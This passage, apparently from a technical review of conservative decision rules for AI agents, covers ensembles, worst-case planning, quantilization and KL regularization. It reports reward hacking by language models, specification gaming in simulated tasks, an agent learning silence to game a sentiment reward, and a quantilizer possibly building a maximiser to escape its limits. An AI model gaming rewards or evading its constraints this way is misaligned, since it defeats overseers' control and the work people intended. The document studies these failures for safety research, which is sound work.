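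They conclude that a more varied ensemble would not solve the problem, since its members would not disagree either. This is plausible if all the members ignore motion, but the paper does not test such an ensemble. It tests only three networks on a single task, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model. It does find that the published model also ignored motion.

Disagreement worked better in familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56 one step ahead but fell to 0.22 after 15 simulated steps. *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports a similar decline in another family of world models, where disagreement stopped tracking the growing error of long simulations and the agent overestimated its reward. Disagreement would therefore be least reliable as a warning in the later steps of a long plan, where the planner most needs one because errors are larger.

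The difference between the predicted and actual next observation was a better signal, and it roughly doubled on the slippery floor. But the robot can measure it only after acting, which is too late if that action causes the disaster.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers also use ensembles to estimate reward. When they train a language model on human preferences, they often score its answers with a second model, called a reward model. The language model may then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

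In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles prevent this. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seeds. For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about the answers a language model produced after training.

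In one test, the reward models picked the best summary from a set of candidates, and a larger model judged that summary against an ordinary one. The table gives the results for the largest size.

| Reward model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models that shared the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Greater variety in the ensemble helped but did not stop reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the original data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became shorter and contained fewer numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. All the models in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so combining their scores did not help. Using the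 lowest of the five scores generally worked less well than the other ways of combining them.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble estimates uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimates it far from its training data, where all its members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Optimisation pushes the language model towards answers far from this data.

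Changing how the agent combines the scores does not solve this problem. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) shows that several common methods are versions of one formula, −k log E[e^(−r/k)], where r is the reward, E is the average over the ensemble and k sets the degree of pessimism. A very large k gives the ordinary average, and a k close to zero gives the lowest score. But if every member values Shortcut at +2, the formula gives +2 for every k.

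Adding more members doesn't remove a shared error either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble with a shared bias converges on the policy that the biased reward favours. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that a panel of four AI judges reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. By their formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would reduce error less than two independent ones would.

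In another test, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to each maths problem. The chosen answer was correct 10.8% of the time when they ranked answers by the lowest of the five judges' scores and 10.0% when they ranked them by the average, which is no clear difference. Accuracy was low partly because the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt.

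Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges each give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 2 and all five overrated it by 6. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as checking the answer to a maths problem, or further assumptions about how the judges make mistakes.

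## Worst-case planning and measures of tail risk

A worst-case planner usually starts from a single world model and guards against every distribution in an ambiguity set around it. This protects the agent from a rare disaster only if some distribution in the set gives the disaster a high enough probability to affect the plan.

### Maximin and robust planning

The oldest worst-case rule, maximin, ignores probabilities. If r(a, z) is the reward from action a when outcome z occurs, the agent picks the action that achieves

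max over a of [ min over z of r(a, z) ]

where z ranges over every outcome the agent considers possible for that action. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the rule with an example by Matthias Heger. Leaving aside a later reward that both policies share, one policy earns 311 on average but sometimes only 44, while the other always earns 310. A plain maximiser picks the first and maximin picks the second.

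Heger also devised a way to learn such a policy by trial and error. The agent keeps an estimate for each action and lowers it whenever a result is worse than the estimate, but never raises it. After one disaster, its estimate for Shortcut would stay at −10,000 however many safe trials followed. Before the disaster, the estimate would be +2, so the agent would have to suffer the disaster to learn to avoid it.

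Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed robust planning for Markov decision processes, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. In the robust version, each state s and action a has its own ambiguity set P(s, a) for the next state s′. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ]

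where the sum runs over the possible next states and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

This formula lets the worst case differ for each state and action, a condition called rectangularity. According to *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the problem is computationally intractable in general but manageable when the sets are convex and rectangular. However, rectangularity adds some excess pessimism. If a plan opens ten valves and the agent knows that exactly one is faulty, a rectangular set still treats all ten as faulty, overstating the risk about tenfold.

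Distributionally robust optimization applies the same idea to a single decision:

max over a of [ min over P in the ambiguity set of E_P[r(a, Z)] ]

Here E_P is the average when the outcome Z follows the distribution P. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The agent is a plain maximiser if the set contains only its own estimate, and it follows maximin if the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes.

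### Averaging the worst cases

CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of cases, is less extreme than maximin. Its formula is

CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, for u from 0 to α

where q(u) is the result that separates the worst fraction u of cases from the rest. Suppose α is 1% and the model gives Shortcut's disaster a probability p below 1%. The disaster then makes up a share 100p of the worst cases, and the rest are +2, so

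CVaR = 2(1 − 100p) − 10,000 × 100p = 2 − 1,000,200p

This equals Routine's value of 1 when p is about 1 in a million. The true probability is 1 in 1,000, so the rule tolerates an underestimate by a factor of about 1,000, which is 100 times the factor a plain maximiser tolerates. For this pair of actions, the tolerated factor is about 10/α, so averaging over the worst 0.01% of outcomes would raise it to about 100,000.

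CVaR is also a worst-case rule. Kuhn and colleagues describe a result, due to Artzner and colleagues and to Delbaen, that a broad class of risk measures can be rewritten as the worst average over some set of distributions. For CVaR over the worst 1%, the set contains every distribution that gives no event more than 100 times its modelled probability. If the model gives a disaster zero probability, so does every distribution in the set, and the same is true for any other α.

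The thousandfold tolerance also requires the agent to calculate CVaR exactly, because an agent that estimated it from 10,000 simulated futures would almost always miss a one-in-a-million disaster.

### Limits at a quantile

Banks have long used a related measure, value at risk, which is the loss they expect to exceed with only a given probability α. It has the same weakness as quantile maximisation. At α = 1%, value at risk excludes Shortcut's disaster unless the disaster's modelled probability is above 1%, so an agent that judged actions by this measure would take Shortcut even with a perfect model.

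A limit on value at risk can also favour the more harmful of two actions. Suppose the limit allows losses above 100 in at most 1% of cases. It then forbids an action that loses 150 in 2% of cases but allows one that loses 10,000 in 0.9% of cases. The average loss is 3 for the forbidden action and 90 for the permitted one.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor who maximises expected utility responds to a limit of α on the chance of finishing below some floor, such as 90% of starting wealth. Protection is most expensive in the worst states of the market, so the investor insures fully against moderately bad states and leaves the worst ones, with a total probability of α, uninsured. When a large loss occurs, it is larger than it would have been without the limit.

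The increase was modest, about 1% to 10% in the cases calculated. But in many realistic cases, losses in the worst states were two to ten times as large under the value-at-risk limit as under a limit on expected losses. These investors know every probability exactly, so the extra losses come from the rule, not from errors in the model.

Basak and Shapiro suggested that this behaviour might explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998. The models themselves also failed in the crisis of 2007–2008. In August 2007, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, described market moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. If price changes followed a normal distribution, the probability of even one such day would be below 1 in 10¹³⁰. More plausibly, the models badly underweighted sudden large moves.

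Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) similarly argue in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* that many institutions may have breached their limits because they overlooked or underestimated the risk of price jumps. In their model, an investor who takes jumps into account insures more fully, which partly corrects the problem that Basak and Shapiro found. A better world model can therefore reduce the harm done by a poor rule, though the banks would have needed that model before the crisis.

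AI researchers still use limits of this kind. In *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2025) train simulated robots to keep their total cost below a threshold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They point out that a limit on average cost doesn't control how often the threshold is broken. That is a good reason to use a quantile when all breaches are about equally bad, as with minor collisions, but not when one breach in a thousand could be a catastrophe.

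### What a Kullback-Leibler set can repair

Many ambiguity sets contain every distribution within a certain distance of the agent's estimate. One popular measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a distribution P and an estimate P̂ is

KL(P, P̂) = Σ P(z) × ln(P(z)/P̂(z))

The result is in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the model gives Shortcut's disaster a probability q, the radius needed to raise it to p is

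p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The agent chooses Routine only if p reaches the break-even point of about 1 in 10,000. When q is much smaller than p, the formula is close to p × (ln(p/q) − 1). If q is one in a million, this gives about 0.0001 × (4.6 − 1), or 0.00036.

| Modelled probability of disaster | Size of underestimate | Radius needed, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 times | 0.00014 |
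| 1 in a million | 1,000 times | 0.00036 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 billion times | 0.0017 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁹⁷ times | 0.022 |
| 0 | deletion | No radius is enough |

Correcting a large underestimate takes little divergence because the formula multiplies the logarithm of the error by p, which is tiny. Making the model's probability q ten times smaller adds only about 0.00023 nats. But if q is zero and p is above zero, the ratio p/q is infinite, and so is the divergence.

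An agent that uses only observed frequencies as its estimate therefore has no protection against outcomes it hasn't seen. If its trials of Shortcut have all gone well, Shortcut's worst-case value is +2 over a KL set of any size. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) makes the broader criticism that if the true distribution is continuous, a KL set around a finite sample, however large the sample, contains it with probability zero.

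The small-radius repair also lowers the value of safe actions. Suppose Routine can also cause a disaster with a loss of 10,000, and the model correctly assigns it a probability of one in a trillion. A radius of 0.0017 raises that probability to 1 in 10,000 too, so Routine's worst-case value falls to about 0, the same as doing nothing. If the model also assigns Shortcut's disaster a probability of one in a trillion, Shortcut's worst-case value is about 1 and the agent takes it. The tolerances in the table therefore hold only if Routine has no disaster whose probability the set can raise. CVaR over the worst 1% would multiply Routine's risk by only 100, leaving it negligible.

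### Sets that can restore a deleted outcome

Exchanging the two distributions in the KL formula lets the set include distributions that give positive probability to outcomes the model gives zero. The new set, which Kuhn and colleagues call a likelihood set, contains every distribution P for which KL(P̂, P) is at most r. If the model is certain that Shortcut gives +2, then KL(P̂, P) is −ln(1 − p), where p is the disaster's probability under P. The set therefore allows p to be as high as 1 − e⁻ʳ, which is almost exactly r when r is small. A radius r of 0.0001 is enough to make the agent choose Routine, provided that the disaster is among the outcomes the set allows.

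Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The worst distribution within a radius r moves a probability of r from +2 to the disaster, so p can be as high as q + r. A radius of 0.0001 again makes the agent refuse Shortcut, whatever the model's estimate. However, most studies of total-variation sets use a restricted version that excludes any outcome with an estimated probability of zero, so it cannot restore a deleted disaster.

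Both calculations assume that the disaster is on the list for Shortcut but not for Routine. If it is on the list for both, and the model has deleted it from both, the worst-case value over a total-variation set of radius r is 2 − 10,002r for Shortcut and 1 − 10,001r for Routine. Shortcut has the higher value at every radius below 1. Once r passes about 0.0002, both values are negative, so if doing nothing is certain to be worth 0, the agent prefers to do nothing. It never chooses Routine, because a set that adds the same danger to every action does not show which action is dangerous.

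A Wasserstein set can distinguish between the actions, because it takes account of how far apart outcomes are. Think of probability as sand. The Wasserstein distance (in its simplest form) is the least work needed to reshape one pile into another, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves:

W(P, P̂) = min over transport plans of E[d(Z, Ẑ)]

Here d is the distance between outcomes, and each plan pairs an outcome Z of P with an outcome Ẑ of P̂. Moving a probability p to a disaster at distance d takes p × d of work. A set of radius r can therefore include distributions that give a deleted disaster a probability as high as r/d.

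Suppose Shortcut takes a robot within 1 metre of a ledge, Routine keeps it 10 metres away, and the model gives falls zero probability. With a radius of 0.0005 metres, the worst-case probability of a fall is 0.0005 under Shortcut and 0.00005 under Routine. Their worst-case values are about −3 and 0.5, so the agent chooses Routine. Any radius between about 0.00011 and 0.001 metres gives the same choice, so the designers have considerable room for error.

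The result depends on how distance is measured. Physical distance is a good guide to falls, but a command that deletes a database may be physically no closer to disaster than one that copies it. If distance is measured by the difference in reward, the worst case lowers every action's expected reward by the full radius, as long as worse outcomes are on its list, so Shortcut again stays ahead of Routine.

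*Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends Wasserstein sets for rare events because they can include outcomes absent from the data. In numerical tests, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) found that Wasserstein sets also produced more realistic worst cases than likelihood sets, which put some of the worst-case probability in a separate region. But a disaster unlike anything in the data may lie in such a region.

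The table assumes that Routine has no disaster on its list.

| Rule | Highest probability it can give a disaster modelled at q | Tolerated underestimate for Shortcut | Can it restore a deleted disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximiser | q | 10 | No |
| Value at risk at 1% | Ignores it unless q is above 1% | None | No |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 100q | 1,000 | No |
| KL set, radius 0.0017 | 1 in 10,000 for q of one in a trillion | About 1 billion | No |
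| Likelihood set, radius 0.0001 | At least about 0.0001 | Any | Yes, if it is on the list |
| Total-variation set, radius 0.0001 | q + 0.0001 | Any | Yes, if it is on the list |
| Wasserstein set, radius r | q + r/d | Any, if r/d is at least 0.0001 | Yes, if it is near enough |
| Maximin | 1 | Any | Yes, if it is on the list |

### Infra-Bayesian sets

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents whose world is too complex for any of their models to be exactly right. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis can specify that every second coin in a sequence lands heads and leave the other coins unspecified. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward, as in distributionally robust optimization. The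 full theory adds terms that keep the agent's plans consistent as it learns.

Such a hypothesis can leave a disaster possible without describing it, whereas an ordinary model assigns zero probability to any disaster it omits. If a set of distributions places no restriction on what follows Shortcut, the worst case includes the disaster, as long as the agent's language of outcomes can express it.

An agent can also hold several hypotheses with different weights and average their worst-case values. Suppose one hypothesis guarantees +2 from Shortcut and the other, with weight w, allows anything down to −10,000. Shortcut is then worth 2 − 10,002w, so the agent refuses it if w is above about 1 in 10,000. The plain maximiser with two ordinary models needed a weight of about 10% on the dangerous model to refuse, because that model gave disaster a probability of only 1 in 1,000.

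Some safety proposals use these ideas. In David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, published in 2022, people and AI tools would build a formal world model that allows for sets of probabilities and verify an AI system's plans against it. Kosoy's own proposal, PreDCA, uses an extension of the theory to identify the people who created an AI and infer what they want. Both are research programmes, not working systems, so there is no evidence yet of how well sets of probabilities would cover real hazards.

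### When every disaster counts

A set broad enough to include every conceivable disaster can stop the agent from acting, as can a penalty on the worst possible change. Under maximin, any chance of the disaster makes Routine as bad as Shortcut, so the agent does nothing if doing nothing is defined as safe. If doing nothing could also end in disaster, all three options are worth −10,000, so the agent is indifferent between them and may take Shortcut.

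In 2003, Chris Gaskett tested Heger's learning method in a simulated world with a cliff, where moves had partly random results. According to Cohen and Hutter's summary, the method's extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Gaskett proposed a milder rule, in which the agent assumes that at each later step it has some fixed probability of taking the worst available action instead of the best one.

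This milder rule can protect against some deleted hazards. An agent whose model contains no gusts of wind would still keep away from a cliff edge, because it knows stepping off would be fatal and assumes it might do so. The rule protects only against disasters the agent knows how to cause. If nothing in its model can make Shortcut end badly, assuming that it will act worse later does not change Shortcut's value.

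### Choosing the size of the set

The usual reply to the charge of paralysis is that data should determine the size of the set, so the agent can start with a large set and shrink it as evidence accumulates. For likelihood sets, Kuhn and colleagues report that a radius proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of observations, gives the least cautious bound that still holds with a chosen confidence when N is large.

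After N safe trials of Shortcut, for example, the agent could keep every disaster probability that would have given such a run at least a 5% chance. The highest of these is about 3/N, or 0.3% after 1,000 safe trials. Shortcut's worst-case value is then about −28, so the agent refuses it. It would accept Shortcut only after about 30,000 safe trials in a row, which has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of happening.

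This is a strong defence against small samples, but it has the same drawback as Laplace's rule, since harmless actions with the same disaster on their list would need about as many trials. If the disaster's loss were 10 million, an action would need about 30 million trials. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 30,000 trials took place on only 100 days, and each day's conditions determined whether the disaster could happen, the agent would effectively have 100 observations. The upper limit would then be about 3%, not 0.01%, so an agent that treated the trials as independent would make its set 300 times too small.

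Designers can also change the shape of the set. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) proposes tighter sets drawn from a Bayesian posterior. These should make the agent less cautious, but they cannot include a hazard that the prior has ruled out. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues guard against every deterministic environment that fits the data and in which small changes have only limited effects. An untried action close to a tried one then can't be much worse. The assumption of limited effects suits gradual hazards, but it fails at a cliff unless the designers allow for very steep changes, and then almost any untried action could be disastrous.

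*Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) objects that a set defined by distance doesn't let designers control which alternatives count as plausible, and uses a finite set of chosen models instead. Designers could, for example, add one model in which Shortcut ends in disaster one time in 1,000 and Routine is safe. Shortcut's worst-case value would then be −8, and Routine's would stay at 1. The designers wouldn't have to decide how probable the added model is, but they would have to think of the disaster themselves.

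## Quantilization and staying close to a trusted policy

People avoid many dangers that they could not list, and a quantilizer can inherit this caution from its base policy.

### Taylor's bound

Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a. The quantilizer ranks all actions by its own estimate of their value and works down the list until it has covered a fraction q of the base policy. It then samples from the actions it has covered, in the same proportions as the base policy. Their base probabilities add up to q, so the agent divides each one by q. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

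Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions in the best fraction, and Q(a) = 0 for all others

If an action straddles the cutoff, the agent counts only the part that fits, and that action gets less than D(a)/q. For every action, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the expected harm from action a, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

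The quantilizer's expected harm is thus at most 1/q times the base policy's. The agent never uses c, so the bound holds even if the agent knows nothing about the harm.

According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilization is the best strategy that keeps harm this low. If an agent took some action a with probability greater than D(a)/q, the guarantee would fail whenever all the harm came from that action. A quantilizer does the best it can within this limit by taking the actions it ranks highest as often as the limit allows.

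### Shortcut when the model omits the disaster

Suppose people take Shortcut 1% of the time and Routine otherwise, and the agent ranks Shortcut first because its world model omits the disaster. With q = 0.1, the top-ranked tenth of the base policy consists of the 1% in which people take Shortcut and another 9% in which they take Routine, so the agent takes Shortcut 10% of the time. The expected loss from the disaster is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 1 per decision. A maximiser with the same model would always take Shortcut, for an expected loss of 10.

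This is a counterexample to the claim that every conservative rule depends on the agent representing the rare outcome. The people in the record don't need to have represented it either, since they may avoid Shortcut out of habit or because of a rule someone wrote after an accident long ago.

The quantilizer still ranks actions by its own estimates, so its tolerated underestimate is ten, the same as a plain maximiser's. Beyond that point, the maximiser always takes Shortcut, while the quantilizer takes it only 10% of the time, no matter how wrong its model is.

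The table shows how the choice of q affects an agent that has deleted the disaster.

| q | How often the agent takes Shortcut | Value per decision, according to its model | True value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1% | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 1.20 | −0.80 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 2.00 | −8.00 |

As q falls, the agent's results seem to improve but get worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of this danger and adds that the failure may come suddenly. At q = 0.01 the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser. Plain imitation would have been the best choice with this faulty model.

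### How safe the base policy is

The bound depends on how much harm the base policy does, so designers need to estimate that harm to choose q. A rare disaster makes it hard to estimate. A record of 1,000 human decisions would contain about ten uses of Shortcut, and the chance that any of them ended in disaster is about 1%. If the disaster's loss were 10 million instead of 10,000, people would lose 100 per decision on average and the quantilizer could lose 1,000, but the record would probably look the same. *Embedded Agency* also raises the questions of where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error.

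Safety therefore depends on the designers' beliefs about the disaster rather than the agent's. This is still an improvement if people have followed the base policy for a long time without serious harm, because that record may include far more decisions than any training set.

The base policy doesn't have to come from people. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that see false rewards in some states. Their quantilizer picks at random among the states where the observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9, but 10 of them actually give nothing. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random and stays there earns at least 0.81 on average, whereas a maximiser might choose a false one. This works only if most of the states above the threshold are genuine.

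A quantilizer might also get around its limits by building another agent. MIRI notes that an agent that accepts any good-enough result could get one by building a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds a successor. The bound does cover the decision to build the successor, including any resulting harm, but the protection depends on how often the people the base policy was modelled on build such systems. If they were AI developers, that might be quite often.

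### Ten small steps

MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This happens because the bound compounds with each step. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 can make any single step up to ten times as likely as under the trusted policy, so it can make a sequence of ten steps up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

Suppose a job includes ten safety checks, people skip each one 10% of the time, and a disaster happens only if someone skips all ten. If people skip checks independently, they cause the disaster once in 10 billion jobs. An agent that considers the checks a waste of time and quantilizes each step will skip all ten on every job. Each choice looks ordinary because people often skip a single check.

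The agent could instead quantilize once over whole plans. The factor would stay at ten, and the disaster would happen at most once in a billion jobs. But the agent would have to spread that factor over the entire job, so on a long job it could improve on people only slightly. Quantilizing each step separately is safe when the harm from each step adds up, as it does when an agent faces Shortcut ten times. Total expected harm is then at most ten times that of the base policy. The designers have to know which kind of harm they face, and the dangerous kind comes from combinations of steps that people have rarely or never tried.

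### Hidden benefits

Taylor's proof assumes that the agent's reward leaves out only harm. Real actions may also have hidden benefits, and a quantilizer can lose these while it multiplies the harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the guarantee to hidden benefits of up to some limit c. If the base policy's average hidden loss is at most k, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

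its expected modelled value − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

Suppose nine tenths of people's actions each have a hidden benefit of 10 and the rest each have a hidden loss of 90. People lose nothing on average, so k is zero. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 happens to rank the harmful tenth highest, it takes only those actions and loses 90 each time, the worst the formula allows. MIRI lists the same weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

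Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer with q below 1 has no guarantee, and only exact imitation has one. This is a serious restriction for an agent with broad responsibilities, because ordinary human work includes maintenance, warnings and other precautions whose value a reward function may miss.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. The agents learned from human demonstrations, and each quantilizer imitated only the demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed reward.

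| Task | Flawed reward | What the reward maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitating all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score, with no penalty for a trick that traps the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

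The quantilizers did better than the reward maximiser in all three tasks. But only Video Pinball met the condition for a guarantee, and in that task imitation did better than the quantilizers. Carey suggests that learning errors may explain some of the gap between theory and practice, since the agents had only a sample of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly. The flaws in these rewards affected ordinary play, so the results provide little evidence about rare disasters.

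### Limits on KL divergence

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a common method, best-of-n sampling, comes close to it. This method generates n answers with a language model and chooses the one that a reward model scores highest. An answer can be chosen only if the language model generates it, so its probability is at most n times its probability in a single sample. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit.

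When developers train a language model on human preferences, they more often use KL regularization, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new policy and the original model. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base policy is at most ln(1/q), or about 2.3 nats when q = 0.1. But an agent with a KL limit of 2.3 nats has much more freedom than that quantilizer, because the limit applies to the average of the logarithm of Q(a)/D(a) over the agent's actions, not to its largest value. If people take some action once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would take it at most once in 100,000, but the agent with the KL limit could take it about one time in five.

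With a penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies each action's base probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the modelled reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is bad, but the reward model scores it 1 point above a good answer. If λ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so 96% of the trained model's answers are bad.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses reward models that overrate only rare answers. Such a model will look accurate when experts check typical answers. Suppose there are 100 kinds of bad answer, which together make up 1 in 1,000 of the original model's output, and each expert label corrects the reward model's error only on the kind of answer it covers. After 70,000 labels on typical answers, about half of the errors would remain. The paper proposes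 labelling answers that an optimised model might plausibly give. By the paper's formula, about 1,500 such labels would correct all 100 errors with 95% probability.

They tested the method on clinical notes and on a task that measured sycophancy. Correcting the reward model with labels on typical answers left the reward hacking in place, while their method reduced it. The theory assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the reward model's scores, which they acknowledge developers typically cannot verify.

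### Imitators that allow too much

So far we have assumed that the base policy is exactly what people do. In practice, the agent has only a model that imitates them, and staying close to the imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. If people never take some action but the imitator gives it a small probability, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and infinity from the people.

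Their main theorem shows that in novel situations, an agent can nearly maximise its reward while staying close to an ideal Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator considers every computable model of human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

For every model of people's behaviour, the imitator's class contains a twin that acts identically until some unprecedented event, then switches to pursuing the agent's reward. If the twin's program is 30 bits longer, its starting weight is about a billion (2³⁰) times lower. As with Cohen and Hutter's disaster model, no data from before the event can change the ratio between the two weights. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the switch a probability of about one in a billion. An agent that makes the switch therefore adds at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator. This increase happens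 only once, even if the agent pursues reward for the rest of its life.

The disaster model kept the agent cautious, but the twin allows it to act less cautiously. The imitator gives too much probability to something people would never do, which is the opposite error from deletion.

More training data helps very little. The agent has to wait for an unprecedented event that is simple to describe, and the simplest one still to come gets more complex as the record grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

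The theorem applies to KL limits, but a quantilizer with the same imitator would do better. With q = 0.1 applied once to its whole future behaviour, it would make the switch at most about once in 100 million times, while an agent with a KL limit of 2.3 nats could make it about one time in eight. A limit on total variation would be worse than either. Cohen and colleagues show that it lets the agent shift probability to the actions with the highest modelled reward, even if the imitation is perfect and people never take those actions.

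One proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model assigns it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help.

### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this effect in a language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation, with Mixtral as both the student and the base policy. A second model scored the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the agent received this score as its reward. They gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation instead of a KL penalty.

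With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which scored a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the rest. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget on the same strategy but was less successful.

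Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared the conversations and rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%. In longer conversations, empty messages became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10, even though the budget per word was smaller. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence instead of the divergence per word or token.

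A policy that people followed at least once in 22,000 conversations would diverge from human behaviour by at most 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they did not measure the agent's divergence from human behaviour. They also did only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little. The experiment was also limited because the agent's silence was a bad result but not a dangerous one.

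A budget of 10 nats is also loose for a quantilizer, since it corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000. The experiment therefore shows how an agent with that much freedom can exploit an imitator, but it does not show whether a q of 0.1 would have prevented this.

### Imitators that allow too little

Neural networks can have the opposite problem and predict what people would do with too much certainty. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts in simulated robot tasks. Each network predicted an average action and a variance around it. The variance collapsed almost to zero in situations far from the demonstrations, where it should have grown.

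The KL penalty then becomes very large, because it depends on the squared distance from the imitator's average action divided by the variance. The penalty therefore forces the agent to copy the imitator most closely where the imitator knows least. In a task where a simulated hand had to open a door, Rudner and colleagues kept the imitator's average actions the same and changed only how they estimated the variance. The agent succeeded at most 20% of the time with neural networks, but nearly 100% of the time with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose variance grows away from the data. Using an ensemble of networks or setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem.

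Such an imitator might also lose rare protective actions, although Rudner and colleagues did not test this. Suppose an emergency arises in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, and people always respond by pressing a stop button. A record of 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of containing no emergency. An overconfident imitator trained on that record may then give pressing the button a probability of one in a million in an emergency. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would press it at most once in 100,000 emergencies, even if its world model correctly predicted the disaster.

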